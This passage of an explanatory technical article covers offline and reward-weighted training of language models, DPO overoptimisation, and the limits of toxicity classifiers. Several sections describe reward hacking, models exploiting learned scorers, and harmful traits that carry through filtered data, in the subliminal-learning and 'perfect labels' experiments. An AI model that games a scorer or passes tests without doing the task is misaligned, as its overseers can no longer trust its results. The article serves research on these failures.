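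They attribute this to the reward model becoming less accurate as the translations move away from the ones it learned from. The same pattern would appear if an existing blind spot compounded over the rounds, and the experiment can't distinguish the two explanations because they didn't track any particular kind of mistake. Either way, the comparison is a reason not to judge repeated rounds by the same score they optimize.

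Later work has kept the loop and changed the scorer. *Beyond Human Data* (2023) simplifies ReST for maths and code, using yes-or-no feedback on each solution and repeating the cycle a few times. Checkable answers leave less room for systematic scoring mistakes, though faulty reasoning can still produce the right number. *ReST-RL* (2025) uses filtering only to choose promising beginnings of solutions, then has the model write and optimise new endings, which is online training. A survey, *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), calls filter quality a critical bottleneck and warns that a model judging its own output may amplify its own biases.

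Real models don't always compound their mistakes as much as the arithmetic allows. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) reports that repeated supervised fine-tuning on model-generated data usually did not amplify the models' traits. This matches the limit when training keeps every response, since equal weights give an amplification of 1. Repeated DPO could amplify traits when each cycle continued from the last model, but not when each cycle started from the initial model. Where traits grew, the models tended to collapse into repetitive fragments, which makes the problem easy to notice.

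Retraining the scorer between rounds also helps. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated this with a reward model as the standard of quality. Overoptimisation shrank from round to round as the new scorers improved, but the gains levelled off after three rounds and it never disappeared. Restarting from the base model was again the most robust choice, though it somewhat limited how far the model could improve.

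Keeping the original data in each round protects less than one might expect. Suppose half of each training mix is original, unfiltered data and the other half is the top tenth of the model's own output. The blind spot's share then grows from 0.2% to 1.1%, 5.6%, 28% and finally about 50%. It levels off there because the original half contains almost no examples from the blind spot. To prevent steady growth at this level of selection, original data would have to make up more than 90% of the mix.

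ReST also applies its filter to the original data, which weakens the protection further. If the pool is half original and half generated, and only the top tenth survives, the blind spot's share of the surviving data grows to 2%, 11%, 56% and then 100% over four rounds. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves that repeated curation raises the expected reward while the reward's variance collapses, and that reusing real data at every step can stabilise the process. But a stable model can still produce blind-spot examples far more often than they appeared in the original data.

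### Text written to please the scorer

People who know how a scorer works can deliberately increase the share of the original data that falls in its blind spot, which the discussion so far has treated as accidental. If a platform pays for highly rated replies, or trains on replies that a public classifier scores highly, some contributors will learn which features raise the score and write replies that have those features but lack the quality they are supposed to indicate.

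The limit still holds, but contributors now control the share that it multiplies. If they write 0.5% of the responses and all of these reach the top of the ranking, they can supply up to 1% of the mix when the filter keeps half the data, and up to half when it keeps only the top 1%. The dataset is fixed by the time training starts, but contributors were already searching for high scores while they wrote it.

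Contributors can supply data that exploits the scorer without intending any harm. The data may come from an assistant already trained online against the same reward model, so its replies already exploit that model's weaknesses. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* describes a similar effect across the web, where people publish the generated images or texts they like best and later models train on them. A later paper, *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), considers malicious curation.

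A practitioner can reduce the risk by using responses written before the scorer became known, or by keeping the scorer private while people are contributing. Limiting the total weight of each source also helps, because it caps a contributor's influence even if all their responses score perfectly, though the limit works less well if one person can pose as many sources. A mild filter reduces what contributors gain by reaching the very top of the ranking. Reading a sample of the highest-weighted responses may also reveal what contributors have learned about the scorer.

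## What staying close to the data does and does not guarantee

The strongest argument for training on fixed data comes from simulated robots that behaved well despite wrong rewards. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced the reward on every step of standard robot behaviour datasets with zero, a random number between 0 and 1, or the true reward multiplied by −1, then trained ordinary offline algorithms on the altered data. Many of the robots outperformed ones trained only to imitate the recordings, and a few outperformed robots trained on the true rewards.

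### Learning from wrong rewards

The clearest example is the hopper, a one-legged robot that should move forward as fast as possible without falling. With random behaviour at 0 and expert behaviour at 100, as before, imitating one of the hopper datasets scores 53.3. ATAC, an offline algorithm, scored 84.8 with the true rewards, 94.0 with zero rewards and 91.5 with reversed ones. The recorded attempts lasted 457 steps on average, out of a possible 1,000. With any of the three wrong rewards, ATAC's hopper stayed up for more than 997 steps.

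Li and colleagues explain this with a small grid world. Reaching a key earns +1 and touching lava earns −1. In the data, attempts that touch lava stop early, while the others run until a time limit. An agent that reaches the key can stay there forever, so attempts that reach it count as the longest.

The algorithm they use is pessimistic, meaning that it gives low values to anything the data don't cover. It subtracts a penalty proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$ from the value of an action that appears $n$ times in the data, and gives an attempt that stops early the lowest possible value. The plan with the highest estimated value is then to copy the longest attempts, which end at the key, whatever the recorded rewards. Training with each of the three wrong rewards produced the same successful behaviour, while plain imitation failed.

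In general, let $\tilde r$ be the recorded reward, right or wrong, and let $c$ be 1 for any action the data never contain in a given situation and 0 otherwise. Write $V_r(\pi)$ for the total reward $r$ that a policy $\pi$ can expect, with later rewards counting for less. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves

$$\max_\pi V_{\tilde r}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_c(\pi) \le 0.$$

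The proof uses the fact that such an algorithm does well under every reward that agrees with the recorded one on the data, including rewards that are much lower elsewhere. One of these is $\tilde r - \kappa c$, which subtracts $\kappa$ for each step outside the data. If $\kappa$ is large enough, a policy can do well only if it almost never leaves the data.

Staying within the data helps only if a policy must behave well to stay there. Li and colleagues say that data have a positive bias when every policy that nearly solves the constrained problem also does well by the true reward. Their main result is that offline reinforcement learning can find a nearly optimal policy if either the rewards are correct or the data have a positive bias, provided the data include what the best policy would do.

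The hopper data have this bias because a fall ends the attempt, so long attempts tend to be good. The half-cheetah, a two-legged running robot, always runs for 1,000 steps, however badly it moves. The table shows scores for ATAC and for IQL, the tested method closest to reward-weighted fine-tuning.

| Dataset | Imitation | Method | True rewards | True rewards, falls deleted | Zero | Random | Reversed |
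|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 53.3 | ATAC | 84.8 | 88.1 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, medium | 53.3 | IQL | 57.4 | 43.0 | 53.1 | 59.0 | 63.0 |
| Hopper, from several policies | 26.7 | ATAC | 101.5 | 99.4 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Hopper, from several policies | 26.7 | IQL | 61.0 | 6.1 | 16.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Half-cheetah, medium and expert | 67.9 | ATAC | 91.5 | no falls | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
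| Half-cheetah, medium and expert | 67.9 | IQL | 94.8 | no falls | 56.5 | 70.8 | 37.9 |

With reversed rewards, ATAC beat imitation on 11 of the 15 robot datasets, though on three of them by less than half a point. IQL beat imitation on only four. But the wrong rewards don't explain all of IQL's failures. Before training on wrong rewards, Li and colleagues deleted the steps on which a robot fell, because otherwise a robot could fall and still stay within the data. With the true rewards, this deletion alone cut IQL's score on the more varied hopper dataset from 61.0 to 6.1. In the cleaner half-cheetah comparison, reversing the rewards took both methods from far above imitation to far below it.

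The experiments also gave the algorithms help that a practitioner with only bad scores wouldn't have. Deleting the falls requires knowing that falls are bad. Li and colleagues chose the settings that control pessimism separately for each dataset and each kind of reward, trying up to four combinations and keeping the one with the best true score.

Under a related theorem, if the data contain only safe situations and some safe policy can stay within them, a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm should visit only safe situations with high probability. To test this, Li and colleagues deleted every step with a safety cost from 16 datasets and trained ATAC on the rest. ATAC stayed within the safety limit on 9 of the 16 tasks, compared with 7 for the best specialised algorithm on each task. But on the four tasks that involved moving in a circle, ATAC's safety cost was about three to six times the limit.

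Li and colleagues warn that offline algorithms may absorb racial or gender biases from the data, and that relabelling the data with different rewards won't easily correct those biases.

### What carries over to single responses

Very little of this survival effect carries over to reward-weighted fine-tuning. A robot avoids unfamiliar situations by planning ahead, and Li and colleagues stress that imitating recorded actions one at a time generally isn't enough. Reward-weighted fine-tuning is also imitation, and it treats a whole response as a single action, so there are no later actions to plan for. A method that predicts future reward token by token, such as ILQL, might recover some of the effect.

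Text datasets usually lack the helpful bias too. Most recorded replies are complete whether they are good or bad, so a chat dataset is more like the half-cheetah data than the hopper data.

In the earlier example of five equally common answers, with true scores from 0.9 to 0.1, the effect of wrong scores depends on how they are wrong. If every score is zero, all the exponential weights are equal, and training becomes ordinary fine-tuning with an average quality of 0.5. Random scores have the same effect on average, but with fewer effective examples. Reversed scores are much worse, and nothing in the method pulls the model back towards the good answers. At $\lambda = 0.1$, they give the worst answer 86% of the weight, and average quality falls to 0.13.

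With non-negative weights, the target distribution contains only recorded responses, so on average it can't be worse than the worst of them. If all five answers are harmless, reversed scores produce a poor target but not a harmful one. A weaker form of the double condition therefore holds, in which the target is acceptable if either the scores are right or everything in the dataset is fit to imitate. For safety, deleting dangerous responses is thus more dependable than giving them low weights, provided the practitioner can find them.

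### From the training mix to the trained model

Even a perfectly harmless training mix doesn't guarantee a harmless model. Let $q$ be the target distribution and let $h$ measure the harm in a response, from 0 to 1. Let $\eta$ be the amount by which the model's average loss on fresh examples from $q$ exceeds the lowest possible loss. This excess equals the KL divergence from $q$ to the model. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result that limits how much two distributions can disagree when their divergence is small, then gives

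$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[h] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_q[h] + \sqrt{\eta/2}.$$

The amplification limit applies to the first term on the right, but the weights don't limit the second. To keep the second term below 0.1, $\eta$ must be below 0.02. The loss adds up over tokens, so a model writing 200-token replies must come within 0.0001 of the ideal loss per token. If it misses by 0.01 per token, $\eta$ is 2 and the bound no longer limits the harm.

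Real models should do much better than this worst case, because most of their differences from the target are probably harmless changes in wording. We can't confirm that from the training mix, so we have to examine what the model writes. The inequality also covers only prompts like those in the dataset. A model trained on harmless replies to cooking questions could answer a question about explosives in any way without increasing its loss on the training mix.

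### Where negative weights send probability

Non-negative weights at least push the model towards recorded text. Probabilities sum to 1, so the model can lower its loss by moving probability from responses that aren't in the data to ones that are. A negative weight lowers the probability of a recorded response but doesn't determine which other responses become more likely.

A simplified model shows where it tends to go. Suppose the model has one adjustable number $z_k$ for each possible response, and gives that response a probability $p_k$ proportional to $\exp(z_k)$. One training step of size $a$ with a weight of −1 on response $j$ changes these numbers by

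$$\Delta z_j = -a(1 - p_j), \qquad \Delta z_k = a\,p_k \quad \text{for every other response } k.$$

The responses that already have the highest probability get the largest boost. Suppose a recorded bad answer has a probability of 20%, and two answers that aren't in the data, one bad and one good, have 60% and 20%. One large step with $a = 2$ cuts the recorded answer to about 2%. The other bad answer rises to 85% and the good one falls to 13%, even though the data contain no evidence about either. In a real language model, the responses share parameters, which makes the result harder to predict.

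DPO has this problem built in. For a preferred response $y_+$ and a rejected one $y_-$ to the same prompt, its loss is

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_+)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_-)}\right),$$

where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1 + e^{-t})$, and a larger $\beta$ holds the model closer to the reference. The loss depends only on the ratio between the two responses' probabilities. Suppose the reference model gives each of them 40%, leaving 20% for everything else. A trained model could raise the preferred response to about 73% and lower the rejected one to 7%. It would get exactly the same loss by giving them 4% and 0.4%, in which case it would nearly always write something that nobody had compared with anything.

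Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, show that this ambiguity is common when preferences cover only a tiny part of the possible text. Their simplest example has three responses and two contradictory labels, one ranking the first response above the second and the other ranking it below. Any model that gives the first two responses equal probability minimises the loss, even if it puts nearly all its probability on the third.

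They also tested whether this failure occurs in actual training, using a small decision tree with three choices at each step. The data contained a single preference between two paths. They first trained a small network to imitate the preferred path, then continued training it with DPO or one of two similar methods, IPO and SLiC. All three methods put substantial probability on paths outside the data and made both paths in the data less likely.

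A fall in the preferred response's probability isn't necessarily a bad sign, though. In experiments with language models, Rafailov and colleagues found that quality improved at first as the preferred responses became less likely, and declined only later.

### Overoptimisation without new responses

In the *CroCo* comparison, offline DPO gained quickly and held its gain, but Rafailov and colleagues found that such gains don't always last. They trained Pythia language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven values of $\beta$. GPT-4 compared each model's summaries with those in the dataset. As the models moved further from the reference model, their win rates rose and then fell, even though no new responses were scored during training.

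The decline began surprisingly early. In runs that let the model move far from the reference, quality peaked after only a quarter of the data and then got worse. Repeated training on the same examples therefore can't be the cause. The smallest models showed signs of overoptimisation almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or none. The win rates fitted the curve that Gao and colleagues had used for online reinforcement learning,

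$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta'\log d),$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, and $\alpha$ and $\beta'$ are fitted constants. A simple quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well, so the match doesn't prove that offline and online overoptimisation have the same cause.

One explanation for the decline is that probability moved to unseen responses. Another is that the models learned the wrong lesson from the preferences, such as that longer summaries are better. Adding a penalty for length didn't remove the overoptimisation and may have made it worse. Keeping the models closer to the reference didn't solve the problem either. At every model size, length explained more of the change in the models' probabilities under a tighter limit than under a looser one. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that a model with little room to change learns the simplest feature first. Staying close to the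 reference limits how much a model changes, but the changes it does make may still be wrong.

These results show that a fixed dataset isn't enough by itself to prevent overoptimisation. Reward-weighted training may not overoptimise in the same way, though, because its non-negative weights don't push probability away from the data. The results also depend on GPT-4's judgements, which may favour certain kinds of summary, and cover models only up to 6.9 billion parameters.

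### What better coverage can guarantee

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, ask whether offline preference data simply contain too little information, or whether algorithms like DPO use the information badly. Their answer is largely the second. They measure how well the data cover a policy $\pi$ with the coefficient

$$C^\pi = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right],$$

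which is 1 when $\pi$ matches the reference model that produced the data, and larger when $\pi$ favours responses that are rare in the data. If $\pi$ gives half its probability to an answer that makes up 1% of the data, the coefficient is about 25. For a reweighted dataset it equals $n/n_{\text{eff}}$, the size of the dataset divided by its effective sample size. The effective sample size is therefore a measure of coverage too.

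A good offline algorithm should do nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well. Naive methods such as DPO have a weaker guarantee, which depends on how well the data cover every policy the model could represent. A single poorly covered policy that looks good by chance can therefore mislead training.

Huang and colleagues propose a fix called χPO, which changes one line of DPO. It replaces the logarithm of each probability ratio $z$ with $z + \log z$, and it also clips extreme values of the difference. The extra $z$ adds the chi-squared penalty from the previous section to DPO's KL penalty. For true rewards between 0 and $R$, the limit on how much more likely a response can become then grows roughly linearly with $R/\beta$ instead of exponentially.

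With the right setting of $\beta$, their theorem limits χPO's shortfall against a comparison policy $\pi^*$ to a constant times

$$V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^*}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of preference pairs, $|\Pi|$ is the number of models that training can choose from, $V$ is a limit on the rewards those models imply, and $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails. This is a real improvement in theory, but it offers little reassurance about an actual language model. A model with a billion 16-bit parameters has a $\log|\Pi|$ of about 11 billion, so the formula calls for far more preference pairs than anyone could collect. The best $\beta$ also depends on quantities that the practitioner doesn't know. These difficulties don't prevent χPO from working better in practice than DPO, but the theorem can't tell us whether it will.

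The χPO theorem assumes that the labels come from the true reward plus random error. If labellers consistently prefer flattering answers, χPO is guaranteed to do well on a reward that includes flattery. It is robust to gaps in the data, but not to systematic errors in the labels.

A popular alternative adds an ordinary fine-tuning loss to DPO to keep the model near its data. Huang and colleagues prove that this can fail to give the same guarantee unless the set of possible models is convex, which is not the case for language models. They also note that online training can reduce overoptimisation when people or AI systems give feedback on the model's new responses. This feedback corrects errors in the learned reward that a fixed dataset would leave in place.

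### Traits that survive filtering

A model can also pick up a trait that no filter would find in any of its training examples. Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, gave a teacher model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that referred to the trait, then fine-tuned a student model on the remaining sequences. The student acquired the trait too. The same happened with harmful tendencies, and when the teacher wrote code or reasoning instead of numbers.

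The effect did not appear when the teacher and student came from different base models, which suggests that the numbers contained no hidden message that a model could learn regardless of its base. Cloud and colleagues proved a related result for a teacher and student that start from the same parameters. If the teacher has taken one small training step from that starting point, then training the student to imitate it for one small step moves the student toward the teacher, whatever the training text is about.

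A fixed dataset gives no protection against this kind of transfer. If the trait isn't visible in individual responses, the scorer can't penalize it. Reweighting doesn't help either, because every response from the teacher can carry the trait. The student can change even when the amplification factor is exactly 1. Practitioners can reduce the risk by using text from people or from an unrelated model, but many fixed datasets come from an earlier version of the model being trained.

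Azarbal and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, found something similar with reward hacking, meaning solutions that pass a test without doing the task properly. They generated solutions with an instruction that encouraged hacking, deleted every solution that hacked, and trained the model on the rest without the instruction. The model hacked more often after this training than before. One plausible explanation is that the remaining solutions still reflected the instruction in their reasoning or emphasis, and the model learned to approach problems the same way without being told to.

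Both experiments show that a dataset's origin matters, because a filter that judges each response correctly may miss what a model learns from the responses together. The text in both came from a model with a bad trait or a bad instruction, so the results don't suggest that filtered data are generally unsafe.

### Does caution offline make online training safer?

Many practitioners train a model on fixed data first and continue online afterwards. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) claim that keeping the model close to its reference in the first stage can make it more likely to exploit a learned scorer in the second, although it might seem that staying close would make this less likely.

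They trained Qwen3-14B, an open language model with 14 billion parameters, with DPO on general chat preferences, using $\beta$ values of 0.310, 1.000 and 2.379, where higher values are more conservative. They then trained each of the three models online on GSM8K maths problems, with the average score from three smaller reward models as the reward. They measured true success by the share of final answers that were correct.

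To measure reward hacking, Sahoo and colleagues divided the learned score and the true accuracy by their starting values, then added up the amount by which the first ratio exceeded the second over training. By this measure, the more conservative models appeared to hack more, with totals rising from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8.

The evidence for this is weak. The paper reports a perfect rank correlation and calls it statistically significant, but three conditions can occur in only six orders, so a perfect increase would arise by chance one time in six. The paper gives no error bars for the totals. $\beta$ also set the strength of the penalty during online training, so the experiment didn't isolate the effect of the offline stage. The online training prompts came from the GSM8K test set.

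The measure may have produced the result. In the least conservative condition, the difference between the learned score and accuracy, each taken relative to its starting value, reached about −3 million, which suggests division by a number close to zero. If the model answered no questions correctly in its first batch, the formula would divide all later accuracy by a constant of about $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$, turning an accuracy of 36% into 3 million. Any batch with a correct answer would then add nothing to the hacking total, which would make this condition look safer than it was. Sahoo and colleagues interpret the mostly negative differences as the learned score overestimating performance, but by their formula, a negative difference means that accuracy had done better than the learned score, relative to where each began.

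Their proposed explanation also has problems. They argue that conservative DPO makes a model's output less varied, which pushes it towards responses that the reward models score unreliably. But entropy, their measure of variety, was almost identical in all three models, at 0.81 to 0.82, and the conservative model's responses were closer to the reward models' training data. The paper also states that entropy falls as $\beta$ rises, while the proof in its appendix derives the reverse. The reward models did disagree more about the conservative models' responses, with an average spread of 2.09 at the highest $\beta$ against 1.80 at the lowest, but the difference is modest and the runs were not repeated.

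Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that three settings are too few to generalise from, but still recommend keeping $\beta$ near 1.08, based on a curve with three adjustable constants fitted to three points. A better experiment would use more settings and several runs of each, keep the online penalty the same throughout, and report accuracy directly. Until then, there is little reason to think that offline caution makes later reward hacking worse. It isn't guaranteed to help either, because once online training begins, the scorer again rates whatever the model learns to write.

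## Using a toxicity or safety classifier as the score

When the goal of weighted training is safety, the score is often a classifier's estimate of the probability that a text is toxic, dangerous or otherwise unacceptable. Baheti and colleagues used a safety classifier as one of their five scoring functions. This probability is harder to turn into a sensible weight than a quality rating because it measures the classifier's confidence rather than how much harm the text could do.

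### What the number means

A typical classifier condenses a text into one number, the logit $z$, and converts it to a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A logit of 0 means a probability of 50%, 4.6 means 99%, and −4.6 means 1%. The classifier is calibrated if these probabilities match how often people agree with it. For instance, people should find toxicity in 70% of the texts that it scores at 0.7.

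In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) warn against treating scores from Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier trained on online comments, as measures of severity. A text that scores 0.7 is, by the classifier's estimate, more likely to be toxic than one that scores 0.5, but it isn't necessarily more toxic.

Suppose a comment has a 90% chance of being rude, and rudeness does 1 unit of harm. Another text has a 2% chance of containing workable instructions for making a poison, which would do 1,000 units of harm. The expected harm is 0.9 units for the comment and 20 for the other text, yet a score based on probability alone ranks the comment as far worse.

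The threshold for rejecting a text should therefore depend on how bad the harm would be. If keeping a harmful text costs $c$ times as much as rejecting a harmless one, and the classifier is calibrated, rejection is worthwhile when

$$p > \frac{1}{1+c}.$$

If missing a harmful example is as bad as flagging a harmless one, the threshold for flagging is a harm probability of 0.5. If missing it is 19 times as bad, the threshold is 0.05. Missing a poison recipe is much worse than missing a rude comment, so no single threshold suits both.

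Low thresholds can discard a lot of harmless text. Welbl and colleagues used Perspective to filter C4, a large collection of web pages in which only 0.6% of documents scored 0.5 or more. A threshold of 0.1 kept 57% of the documents, and 0.05 kept 22%. Lowering the threshold from 0.1 to 0.05 removed another 131 million documents. If the scores were calibrated for web pages, at least 118 million of those weren't toxic. Any toxic text that the stricter filter misses also becomes about 4.5 times as common as it was in the unfiltered data.

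A classifier can be calibrated overall and still be wrong about particular groups of texts. Suppose that half the posts scoring 0.3 are formal and half are slang, and that people find 50% of the formal ones toxic but only 10% of the slang. Overall, people find 30% of these posts toxic, which matches the score, but 0.3 is much too low for the formal posts and much too high for the slang.

### From probabilities to weights

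Let $s = 1 - p$ be the probability that a text is safe. A confident classifier scores most texts near 0 or 1, so the exponential rule $\exp(s/\lambda)$ gives most texts roughly one of two weights. At $\lambda = 0.2$, a text scored near 0 gets about 0.7% of the weight of a text scored near 1, so the rule almost filters out the low-scoring texts.

This keeps amplification far below the worst case for exponential weights. If 98% of texts score near 1 and the rest near 0, the largest weight is 1.02 times the average, so a dangerous text that the classifier wrongly passes becomes only 2% more common.

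Using the raw logit as the score removes this protection. The logit for safety is $\log(s/(1-s))$, so at a temperature of 1 the weight equals the odds, $s/(1-s)$, which have no maximum. The table shows each weight relative to the weight of a text with a 99% chance of being safe.

| Probability of being safe | Exponential weight on the probability, λ = 0.1 | Exponential weight on the logit, λ = 1 |
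|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00006 | 0.0001 |
| 0.5 | 0.007 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 1.09 | 10 |
| 0.99999 | 1.11 | 1,010 |

The two rules give similar weights to clearly unsafe texts but very different weights to texts the classifier scores as safe. If 9,990 texts score 0.99 and ten score 0.99999, logit weighting gives those ten half the total weight. The effective sample size falls from 10,000 to about 40, and the largest weight is about 500 times the average.

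There is little reason to trust the classifier's ranking of those ten texts. Checking a claimed error rate of 1 in 100,000 would take hundreds of thousands of labelled examples, and an extreme logit may reflect only a polite tone or a bland subject.

Calibration also matters more for weights than for filters. Doubling every logit doesn't change the order of the texts, so a filter that keeps the safest 90% still selects the same ones. When the weights are based on logits, doubling the logits has the same effect as halving the temperature. Anyone who uses logits should therefore cap the weights.

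### Five ways to train on a toxicity score

The most direct comparison of filtering and reward weighting with a toxicity classifier dates from 2023. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, trained language models from scratch, so the score influenced everything the models learned. Each model had 124 million parameters and trained on 3.3 billion tokens of general text. A classifier called Detoxify, trained on online comments, scored the training text sentence by sentence. The researchers compared standard training with five alternatives:

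- Filtering removes documents whose sentences are too toxic on average.
- Reward-weighted regression (RWR) multiplies each sentence's loss by $\exp(-p/\beta)$, where $p$ is the probability of toxicity and $\beta$ is the temperature.
- Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) does the same with the advantage in place of the score.
- Unlikelihood training imitates acceptable sentences and makes the tokens in toxic ones less likely.
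- Conditional training puts a marker for "good" or "bad" before each sentence. To generate text, the user starts the model with the "good" marker.

Samples from the standard model had an average toxicity score of 0.0141, compared with 0.0011 with conditional training. Filtering also worked well. RWR and AWR improved only slightly on standard training, and they seemed to damage the models' general abilities. The table includes scores on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, where higher is better. The table also covers a second experiment, in which the models learned to avoid personal information such as email addresses.

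| Training method | GLUE, toxicity models | Batch size | GLUE, personal-information models | Batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 72.1 | 64 | 72.1 | 64 |
| Conditional | 71.4 | 64 | 72.5 | 64 |
| Filtering | 71.0 | 64 | 71.4 | 64 |
| Unlikelihood | 68.8 | 64 | 72.9 | 64 |
| AWR | 66.0 | 1,024 | 72.7 | 64 |
| RWR | 58.2 | 1,024 | 70.1 | 64 |

The toxicity model trained with RWR did only about five points better than a model with no pretraining, which scored 53.4. The weights are unlikely to be the cause, because they left the loss almost the same as in standard training. Korbak and colleagues set $\beta$ to 1, so every weight lay between 0.37 and 1, and most were close to 1 because few sentences were toxic. But the batches were 16 times as large as in standard training, so the model received about a sixteenth as many updates on the same amount of text.

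The mild temperature also explains why RWR reduced toxicity so little. Even the most toxic sentence kept 37% of its weight, so a model that imitated the weighted data perfectly would have reduced toxicity by at most about 63%. Conditional training reduced the average score by 92%. In the personal-information experiment, $\beta$ was 10 and the scores were tiny fractions, so RWR was practically identical to standard training.

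Korbak and colleagues chose these temperatures by comparing the models on their scores and their similarity to GPT-3, a much larger model. If they tried sharper settings, those presumably looked worse on balance. Still, their results are weak evidence against reward weighting in general, because the versions they report hardly weighted the data.

Conditional training is similar to filtering, because a model that has learned the markers perfectly will, after the "good" marker, produce only the kinds of sentence that the classifier accepted. It therefore has the same blind spots as a sentence filter and amplifies them just as much. Its advantage is that the model can still learn facts and grammar from rejected sentences. A sentence apparently counted as good only if its predicted probability of toxicity was below about 0.06%, a level at which calibration is hard to check.

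To test the models under attack, Korbak and colleagues had another language model write prompts likely to provoke toxic replies. Over ten rounds, it used the most successful prompts as examples for writing new ones. The most effective prompts listed for the standard model produced replies with an average toxicity of 0.96, compared with 0.16 for conditional training and 0.008 for unlikelihood training. But the unlikelihood model was very bad at predicting the last word of a passage, so it may have seemed safer partly because it was a worse language model. For every method, the attacks were still becoming more effective after ten rounds.

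Detoxify, the classifier that scored the training data, also produced all these toxicity scores. If it consistently missed politely worded abuse, for example, a model could write a lot of it and still score well. Korbak and colleagues did not have people rate the toxicity of the samples, so the experiment shows that training can lower a classifier's score, but not how much safer the text became.

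One early follow-up, Google's PaLM 2, got good results on toxicity by adding markers to only a fraction of its pretraining data. But *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) reports that most pretraining still uses basic rules to remove a small amount of harmful content, for example by blocking certain web addresses or explicit profanity.

### Where classifiers and people disagree

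Welbl and colleagues had people rate the toxicity of model outputs. They trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on C4, using Perspective to filter the data at three thresholds. Each model then wrote 25 continuations of each prompt in a set. The table shows how often at least one of the 25 scored above 0.5 for toxicity, along with each model's accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage.

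| Filter threshold | Documents kept | Toxic at least once, harmless prompts | Toxic at least once, toxic prompts | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 44% | 87% | 50.1% |
| 0.2 | 85% | 28% | 63% | 48.5% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 20% | 56% | 43.9% |
| 0.05 | 22% | 17% | 41% | 34.9% |

The mildest filter produced most of the improvement on harmless prompts and reduced accuracy only slightly. The strictest filter reduced LAMBADA accuracy below the 41.9% scored by an unfiltered model less than a third of the size.

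Welbl and colleagues used Perspective both to filter the data and to measure these results, so they also had at least three people rate each of 300 continuations per model. Average human ratings of toxicity fell along with Perspective's scores, so the filter was removing something that people also considered toxic. But as the interventions got stronger, people disagreed more with Perspective's highest scores. After the strongest interventions, most of the continuations that Perspective rated as likely toxic were false positives.

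As training makes a model less toxic, a larger share of the texts that the classifier flags can be harmless, even if the classifier's error rates stay the same. Suppose it catches 90% of toxic texts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If 5% of the model's output is toxic, 83% of the flagged texts are toxic. If training reduces the toxic share to 0.1%, only 8% of them are. After that, the model can lower its toxicity score mainly by avoiding harmless text that looks toxic to the classifier.

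Among continuations that scored above 0.5, the word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of the standard model's and 30.2% of the most strictly filtered model's. One of the researchers read 50 such continuations and judged 32% to be false positives, 34% unclear and 34% toxic. Perspective's scores partly reflected toxicity and partly the mention of a minority.

Its definition of toxicity is also narrow, covering language that is rude, disrespectful or likely to make someone leave a discussion. Even a perfect toxicity classifier would pass wrong medical information and lies that mislead voters, which Welbl and colleagues point out can be harmful without being toxic in this sense.

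### Whose language the filter removes

Perspective gave tweets in African-American English an average toxicity score of 0.36, compared with 0.26 for tweets in "White-aligned English". It scored 27.9% of the first group above 0.5 and 15.4% of the second. Many of the additional flags could be wrong, though these figures alone don't prove it. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) explains that toxic labels in the classifiers' training data often coincide with African-American English and mentions of minorities, and the classifiers learn that association.

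Weighting tweets by $1 - p$ instead of filtering them leaves those in African-American English at almost the same disadvantage. A filter at 0.5 keeps 72.1% of the tweets in African-American English and 84.6% of the others, a ratio of 85%. The linear weights average 0.64 and 0.74 for the two groups, a ratio of 86%.

Welbl and colleagues measured how filtering changed trained models' ability to predict different kinds of text. Predictions got worse for every group they examined, but most of all for text about or by marginalised groups. Their unfiltered model predicted text about male and female actors equally well, but the filtered model did worse on text about the women. Among the ethnic groups, predictions worsened most for text about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted best.

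Human raters also disagreed with Perspective about the models' output. After strict filtering, Perspective flagged continuations as toxic for 22% of prompts in African-American English and 14% of prompts in White-aligned English. Human raters found similarly low toxicity for both dialects, though they rated only 100 samples per group and model.

The limit on amplification stops a kind of text from becoming too common, but it doesn't stop it from disappearing. The model's average loss doesn't reliably reveal the problem either. Welbl and colleagues prove that a filter on a model's output that accepts every text with probability at least $\epsilon$ can raise the loss on a text of $n$ tokens by at most $-\log(\epsilon)/n$ per token. Suppose a filter accepts texts about women only once in 100 million attempts. The loss on a 100-token text rises by at most 0.18 per token, even though the filtered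 model will practically never produce a text about women.

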